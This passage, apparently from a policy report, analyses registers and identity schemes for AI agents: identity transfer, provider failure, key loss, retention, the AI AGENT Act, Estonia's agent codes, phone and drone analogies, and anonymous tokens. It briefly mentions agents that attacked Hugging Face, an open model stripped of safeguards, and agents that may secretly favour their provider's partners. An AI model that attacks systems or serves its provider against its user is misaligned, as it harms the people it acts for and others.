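The LEI system handles mergers well because the issuer closes the absorbed company's record and links it to the surviving company's LEI. It has more trouble verifying ownership. Nearly all holders report whether they have a parent company. But where the direct parent has an LEI, issuers could fully confirm only 51.2% of the relationships from other documents, and another 42.6% were based on the company's own statement.

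Drake's proposed agent register would not record a sale, because it doesn't record the operator. The identity belongs to the agent, and whoever controls the key controls the identity. In an earlier version, Drake made handles non-transferable, reasoning that identity can't be transferred, but an operator could still sell the computer that holds the key.

When an agent is sold, a register that names operators could require the buyer and seller to sign the transfer, and keep the seller's name attached to everything the agent did before the sale. The buyer would need its own identity check and new keys. Shops could then lower the agent's spending limit for a month. They shouldn't discard its record entirely, because that would give the buyer and seller a reason to hand over the keys privately and leave the seller's name on the register.

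### When a provider fails

Identity providers also close, and their customers then need a new provider. RegisterFly, an American domain registrar, collapsed in 2007 amid a dispute between its owners, and many customers lost control of their domain names. ICANN eventually moved about 850,000 names to GoDaddy. It also began enforcing a rule that registrars deposit copies of their customer records with an independent company, known as data escrow.

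When an issuer in the LEI system closes, another routinely takes over its records. The FSB counted four such cases since 2019. It noted that one of the four issuers had weak data quality scores in the months before it closed, which suggests that a register could watch for failing providers. In the second quarter of 2026, the Zagreb stock exchange stopped issuing LEIs and a newly accredited Croatian agency took over its roughly 2,200 records.

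Drake requires the registry to produce encrypted copies of its records so that a successor can restore every identifier unchanged. The October version no longer lets organisations run their own namespaces, whose records would have depended on those organisations surviving.

If a registrar loses its accreditation, Drake would not move that registrar's agents to another one. Each agent would keep its identifier but have no registrar until it chooses one and signs the transfer. This respects the operator's choice, and abandoned agents would remain without a registrar. But because Drake suggests credentials that last about five minutes, an honest operator could lose access to shops almost at once. The governing authority could prevent this by issuing temporary credentials during a grace period of a few days.

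### Lost keys and abandoned agents

Under Drake's rules, an agent replaces a key by signing the request with a key that still works. The registry adds the new key and permanently disables the old one in the same step, so the record has no gap. An operator can keep a spare security token for emergencies. An operator without a spare permanently loses control of the agent's identity if its device breaks.

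A small operator whose computer broke would have to start again as a newcomer. Drake makes this rule harsh on purpose, because an attacker could otherwise claim to have lost a device and take over somebody else's agent. A register that knows the legal person behind the agent could let that person recover the identity with company documents, but it would have to guard against forged ones. Drake's optional "sponsor hold" addresses the related problem of a stolen key. While the hold is on, nobody can change keys or move the agent without the registrar's agreement, and the registrar can't make those changes by itself.

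Only the agent can close its own entry, by signing with a working key. If its operator went bankrupt, the entry would stay open indefinitely, and nobody could tell from it whether the agent was idle or abandoned. LEI issuers, by contrast, can mark a company's record as retired if public sources show that the company has dissolved, after trying to confirm this with the company. An agent register could mark an entry as dormant after a missed renewal and require a new identity check to reactivate it.

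Abandonment is more dangerous where the identifier is a web address, as under Web Bot Auth. When the owner stops paying for a domain name, somebody else can eventually buy it, publish new keys there and sign requests as the old agent. Any shop that still had the address on its approved list would accept those requests. Drake avoids this by never reassigning an identifier. A register of web addresses would have to check for changes of ownership and remove the affected agents.

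### How long to keep the records

A register has to keep a retired agent's records for as long as victims can sue. The AI LEAD Act's four-year limit starts when the harm is discovered, so a victim could sue long after the agent was retired. The EU's new product liability rules generally end claims ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A reasonable minimum is to keep the record linking an agent to its operator for ten years after retirement, and longer if the agent could injure people.

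Keeping register entries takes little storage. An operator that created 10,000 entries a day, each of 2 kilobytes, would add about 7 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a harder problem, because a hobbyist's entry is personal data, which EU law allows organisations to keep only as long as they need it.

Drake can keep every record forever partly because the public ones contain no contact details. A register that names operators could split each record into a public part and a sealed part. The identifier, the dates and the reason for closure would stay public permanently, so that nobody could reuse the identity. The operator's name would be sealed, and a court could open it until the register's keeper deleted it at the end of the retention period.

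## Can governments make operators register, and whom would a mandate miss?

A register contains only the operators that join it, even if it is accurate and well funded. Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to insist on dealing with registered agents, especially for loans and service contracts, where one side must trust the other for months. They still want the law to make registration compulsory eventually, because they see four situations where market pressure fails.

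### Where market pressure fails

Customers can refuse to hire an unregistered agent, but many victims never chose to deal with the agent at all. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, for example, had no chance to check anything beforehand. Agents can also present forged credentials or falsely claim to belong to a company. Sometimes both sides want secrecy, as when a money launderer pays a seller of illegal goods. Some honest businesses would also rather not check, because checking costs money, delays sales and turns customers away. Arbel and colleagues call this wilful blindness.

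A mandate would probably work best on these last businesses, since they want to obey the law and would start checking if required to. It would do little about the money launderer and the seller, who are already breaking more serious laws. It would help the pedestrian only if the vehicle left some trace that led to its entry in the register.

### A duty on both sides

Arbel and colleagues propose requiring agents that take economically significant actions to be registered through an A-corp and to present credentials. Businesses would have to check those credentials, and those that didn't could share liability for any harm the agent caused. Payment systems could shut out unregistered agents, and anyone who presented forged credentials could face prosecution. A milder version would cover only risky fields such as finance, health care, critical infrastructure and driving.

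The duty to check matters because a government can't find many unregistered agents by itself. In the earlier base case, when a tenth of services rewarded identified agents, an operator lost $2,000 a year by identifying its agent. A fine would change the operator's decision only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeded $2,000.

| Who looks for unregistered agents (illustrative) | Chance of catching an operator in a year | Fine needed |
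|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | 1% | More than $200,000 |
| Inspectors and payment companies | 10% | More than $20,000 |
| Inspectors, payment companies and most large shops | 40% | More than $5,000 |

Many small operators could not pay $200,000, so a larger fine is a poor substitute for more checking.

Shops can't always tell agents from people, so legislators would have to decide how thoroughly a shop must check. A shop that was liable for every agent it missed might demand identification from everyone, but Arbel and colleagues don't want to put any new burden on people who shop for themselves. If shops had to check only the agents that announced themselves, only honest operators would bear the burden.

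### What the AI AGENT Act would require

US Senator Mark Warner released the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. It covers agents that a user has expressly authorised to act on a large online platform, meaning one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These platforms would have to let users delegate shopping, posting and account settings to an agent of their choice, through an interface open to competing agents on fair terms.

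In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent used that interface. A provider is anyone who offers or operates such an agent, so a hobbyist who runs one only for themselves would also have to register.

The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, in which they vouch for their own compliance. The FTC or a certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't specify whether the agent may work in the meantime. If it may, a fraudster could operate for six months before anyone examined the application. If the agent has to wait for approval, one earning $100 a day, as in the earlier example, could lose $18,000. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) promises a system "swift enough to approve innovative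 user services", which suggests that honest providers aren't meant to wait that long.

Registered agents would owe their users duties that no contract could waive: to protect users' data, follow instructions, avoid benefiting at the user's expense and keep real-time records. Certification by an independent body would create a rebuttable presumption that an agent met these duties. The FTC could not recognise a certification body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. A body with three equally large clients would still qualify, though it would lose a third of its income if it offended one of them.

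The FTC could deregister a provider that breached its duties, and it would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. The maximum fine was a little over $53,000 per violation in 2025, so a provider that misused 1,000 customers' data could owe up to about $53 million.

Platforms could charge agents that make unusually heavy use of the interface. Any fee would have to be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and a provider could ask the FTC to review it. This would make it harder for a dominant platform to charge operators as much as access is worth to them. A platform that denied an agent access on security or privacy grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally set at 14 days.

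Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) shows that the bill kept the draft's main features. The U.S. Senate's record of the introduction lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill was referred to the Commerce Committee. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

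### Why an operator could still stay unregistered

The bill requires registration to use a particular interface but does not forbid unregistered agents. Platforms may refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, but they don't have to. CyberScoop notes that the FTC could remove a provider from its list but couldn't stop platforms from dealing with that provider.

An operator could also avoid the interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and visit a platform as if they were the user. Perplexity's Comet works this way, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling leaves that route open for now. For such an agent, registration is worth only what the official interface adds, such as greater reliability and protection from sudden blocking. If the browser already brings in $10,000 of business a year and the interface would raise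 that to $11,000, the operator gains from registering only if the duties cost less than $1,000 a year.

The bill protects users more than other people an agent might harm. An agent would have to show its records to its user on request, but it could delete them if the user had told it to, so a user who directs scam calls could have the evidence erased. Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill also leaves open who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. If a user asks for a good hotel in New York and the agent books one far more expensive than the user expected, the loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider.

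### Can anyone check that an agent is loyal?

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can yet enforce these duties. An auditor can see from a log that an agent bought the more expensive shoes, but AI models' explanations of their own reasoning are not reliable enough to establish why. The agent may have favoured a shop that pays its provider, or it may have wrongly guessed that the customer cared more about comfort than price. Tracing a bad result to one agent is even harder when several work together.

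This objection applies less to duties that an auditor can test. An auditor can check whether an agent sends customer data to advertisers, or give it 1,000 invented shopping tasks and count how often it picks its provider's partners. Goodman also thinks that legal requirements can advance auditing methods if the government has the capacity to support them. But a certificate issued before those methods exist would create a presumption of loyalty that nobody had properly tested.

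Goodman also worries that the FTC may lack the independence that registration, in particular, requires. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire members of independent agencies. An agency that decides which agents may use the largest platforms could come under pressure to favour a president's allies or punish critics. Publishing the reasons for each decision and allowing a quick appeal to a court would reduce that risk. The risk also gives operators less reason to register, because a business built on the interface could lose access for reasons unrelated to its agent's conduct.

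### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's plan to give AI agents their own ID numbers starts from a benefit to the people who use agents. Estonians log in to services and sign contracts with a state digital identity. When the government announced the plan in June 2026, it presented the numbers as a way to avoid handing a bot that entire identity (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, responded to some headlines about granting rights to bots by saying that the plan had the more modest aim of extending Estonia's existing system of delegated authority to agents.

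The detailed bill came in October. Each "agent code" would be linked to a person and stored in a shared register, so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the government had planned to let both people and companies register several agents, but narrowed the plan so that initially only individuals can register, with one agent each.

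*Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) reports that the government allowed 12 days for consultation on its AI agent bill. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of objections, calling the bill incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous as written. Arne Ansper, its development manager, argued that a code in a register doesn't make an agent secure. He said the agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign as securely as a person can with an Estonian ID card, and that if people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, attackers would target those agents.

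No ministry had approved the bill by the deadline; only the State Chancellery had. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own but would let people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her reply addresses the fear of legal personhood better than it addresses Ansper's concern, because a bank still needs to know that the agent presenting a code is the one its owner registered.

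*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a code. Parliament still has to pass it, and registration would be voluntary. The scheme would at first exclude companies, including the price-comparison firm in the running example. Estonia would therefore learn whether citizens want traceable agents, but little about whether businesses would register theirs.

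### Other national rules

China has gone further towards making registration compulsory, although its existing filing rules cover services, not individual agents. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file details with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. The regulator learns who offers a service, but a shop still can't identify the agent that placed an order. The registration platforms China is building for agents could make that possible.

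Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. Organisations that follow it limit what their agents can do, keep named people accountable and give agents identities that can be traced to them. The framework suits companies that already want to manage their agents well.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to register them in a public database. Ordinary shopping agents aren't among those systems. The Act also requires AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI, unless it is obvious. But when an agent fills in a shop's web form, there may be no person at the other end, so the rule does little to help the shop identify agents.

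The US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control their access. NIST's standards are voluntary, but the AI AGENT Act would give the agency 180 days to identify or write standards for checking an agent's registration and communicating revocations in real time. If a mandate took effect before such standards existed, shops would have to check credentials that their software couldn't read.

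### What happened when phone companies had to sign calls

American phone companies have already faced a two-sided mandate. Fraudsters often make calls appear to come from a local number or a bank. Under STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards designed to counter this, the caller's phone company signs each call and gives it one of three grades. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The company at the other end checks the signature and can label or block a suspicious call.

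The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to start signing calls by 30 June 2021, with later deadlines for small ones. Three years later, only about 40% of calls arrived with a signature, according to monthly figures from TransNexus, which sells call-signing software. The figures come from its customers' networks, so the national share may differ. One reason for the low share is that the signature travels only over internet-based phone networks, and a single older link along the way removes it.

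The effect on unwanted calls is unclear. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 58 billion automated calls in 2019 and 53 billion in 2024, including legitimate reminders. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, but prosecutions, better blocking and a shift to text messages could all have contributed.

A valid signature was also only as reliable as the company that gave it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The caller had spoofed another person's number, but Lingo Telecom still gave the calls an A. It later paid a $1 million penalty. Lingo was vouching for a customer that paid it to carry calls, and an agent's identity provider faces the same conflict of interest.

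The FCC had more success excluding unregistered providers from the phone network. Since September 2021, phone companies have had to refuse calls from any provider that isn't listed in an FCC database, where providers file their plans to stop illegal calls. Exclusion hurts a provider immediately and requires no trial or fine. But many filings were defective, and the FCC was slow to act on them. It warned 2,411 providers in December 2024 and removed more than 1,200 in August 2025, nearly four years after the rule began. An agent register could face the same backlog unless software checked entries as they arrived.

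### What happened when drone owners had to register

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required most drone owners to register since December 2015. Registration costs $5, lasts three years and covers all of a hobbyist's drones, while commercial operators pay for each drone. Nearly 300,000 owners signed up in the first 30 days, when the FAA refunded the fee. A court struck down the rule for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December. By late 2024 the FAA had about 790,000 drones on its register.

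These numbers show that a cheap, simple mandate can get many ordinary people to register. The compliance rate can't be calculated from them, because the FAA can't count drones that nobody has registered. The rule also exempts hobby drones that weigh 250 grams or less, and the manufacturer DJI released a popular model that weighs 249 grams. If a law on agents applied only above a spending limit of $100, many operators would presumably set their limits just below that.

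A register helps a bystander only if someone can match the drone to its entry. Drones that need registration must therefore broadcast an identifier, their own position and the pilot's position. The FAA has enforced this requirement, called Remote ID, since March 2024. Anyone nearby can receive the broadcast, but only the authorities can link the identifier to a name. Remote ID is close to the number plate that Hadfield and colleagues want for AI agents.

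The US Government Accountability Office reported in June 2024 that many police forces knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA hadn't finished the system that would let them look up drone owners quickly. Owners had paid for equipment whose signals hardly anyone was using. The FCC, by contrast, required phone companies, whose computers handle every call, to do the checking. Agents are more like phone calls than drones in this respect, since shops and payment companies could check their credentials automatically.

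### Who would stay outside

A fraudster gains nothing by registering honestly, and could register under a stolen identity or pay somebody else to do it. A mandate can still make fraudsters easier to spot by removing honest agents from the unregistered group. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 of 10,000 agents are malicious and never register. If only 20% of the honest agents register, about 2.5% of unregistered agents are malicious, and a shop would be foolish to refuse them all. If 95% register, the figure is 29%. A shop then has good reason to refuse unregistered agents, although this would also exclude 490 honest ones. Police could also act against an operator for failing to register, without first proving fraud.

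A registration mandate could miss **people who run open-weight models at home**. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it without going through a company. A government could order developers to build a registration check into such models, but users could remove it. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of one of OpenAI's published models from which other people had removed most of the safeguards. Most people who run these models at home are hobbyists with harmless aims, and a free ten-minute form would get more of them to register than the threat of a fine they don't know about.

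A US agency can't easily inspect or fine a foreign operator, whose agent can reach American shops from any country. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise one another's registered agents if they meet minimum standards, as they do with foreign companies. A country that sold easy registrations would undermine the rest, so each country would need the right to stop recognising another's register. The FCC partly solved this problem for phone calls by placing duties on the "gateway" companies that bring foreign calls into the US. The web has no such gateways because a foreign agent connects directly to the shop.

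### Control at payment, hosting and network firms

A government that can't reach an operator may be able to reach a company that the operator depends on.

| Company | What the law could require | Agents it would reach | Agents it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company | A registered operator before an agent can pay | Shopping and booking agents | Agents that only read, send messages or break into systems |
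| Hosting company | Proof of identity from anyone who rents a server | Agents running in data centres | Agents on home computers or on servers in lenient countries |
| Company selling access to an AI model | A registered operator for each customer that runs agents | Agents built on that company's model | Agents built on open-weight models |
| Internet provider | A credential on all traffic from agents | Most agents, in principle | Agents whose traffic looks like a person's |

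Payment companies are the most promising intermediaries. They already identify their customers, they lose money to fraud, and a foreign fraudster who wants an American's money usually has to go through one. Their checks would also leave a hobbyist free to run an agent that only reads web pages. But the checks would not have helped against the attack on Hugging Face, because no agent needed to buy anything.

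Hosting companies could identify some of the operators a mandate would miss. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Such a rule would give investigators the name of the customer who rented a server, but it would not have improved OpenAI's supervision of its own computers.

Internet providers are the worst place for a check, even though they see the most traffic, because encryption hides most of it. They would have to monitor everyone to find a few operators, either by guessing which connections belong to agents or by forcing customers to install software that reveals this.

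### The privacy objection

A mandate can expose ordinary people even if it covers only payments and hosting. The register would show who runs agents, and the records of checks could show where those agents went. An agent may look up an illness, a divorce lawyer or a banned newspaper for its user. Arbel and colleagues answer with the example of a credit card. The shop confirms that the card is valid, and only the bank knows the cardholder's name unless a legal order compels the bank to reveal it. This protects the customer from the shop, but not from the bank or anyone else who obtains its records.

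From 2007, South Korea required its biggest websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of one Korean internet company. The Constitutional Court struck down the law the following year, finding no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased and noting that users had moved to foreign websites. Requiring agents to be registered could similarly drive cautious users to foreign or unregistered agents.

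The privacy objection is weaker for a company that sells an agent to thousands of customers. Companies already have to disclose who they are to trade, and naming the operator doesn't reveal its customers. A hobbyist is both operator and customer, so naming the operator identifies the customer too. A law could therefore require companies to register publicly and offer individuals a less revealing form of registration.

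### Limiting abuse without naming anyone

Eric Rescorla and Richard Barnes, who have helped design security protocols for the internet, propose anonymous authentication for automated visitors. Website operators often want to stop one visitor from making a million requests, and they can do that without knowing the visitor's name. Privacy Pass, an existing internet standard, offers one way to enforce such a limit. An issuer checks a person once, then gives their agent a fixed number of tokens a day. The agent spends a token at each website, which can verify that the issuer signed it but not whom the issuer gave it to.

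One version uses a blind signature, the digital equivalent of Friedman and Resnick's sealed envelope. The issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d*, keeping only the remainder after division by *N*, gives back the original number. To get a token *m* signed, the agent picks a random number *r* and sends the issuer *m* × *r*^*e*, which hides *m*. The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns the result, *m*^*d* × *r*. The agent divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen.

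In a small example, let *N* be 33, *e* be 3 and *d* be 7. The agent wants a signature on 5 and picks 2 as its random number. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder when 40 is divided by 33, which is 7. The issuer computes 7⁷, takes the remainder in the same way and returns 28, which the agent divides by 2 to get 14. The shop confirms that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the token first, so nobody can work out *d* or forge a signature.

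If each person gets 500 tokens a day, a shopper's agent will rarely run out, but someone copying a million pages a day would need 2,000 identities. The website, or the issuer on its behalf, keeps a list of spent tokens so that nobody can use one twice. The issuer must also use the same published key for everyone, because a separate key for each customer would reveal who was spending the token.

This protection still depends on the issuer's first check. An issuer that accepts 2,000 fake people has given the scraper its million tokens, and honest users might sell the tokens they don't need. A small issuer offers less privacy, because if only three people took tokens that morning, a website that shares records with the issuer can guess who is visiting. The tokens also don't let a shop recognise an agent that misbehaved yesterday. That would require a lasting pseudonym like the ones Friedman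 and Resnick describe.

Anonymous tokens therefore suit activities where the main danger is volume, but agents that handle money still need a traceable identity. A hobbyist's agent could use anonymous tokens to compare running shoes at 50 shops, then show a traceable identifier only to the shop where it buys a pair.
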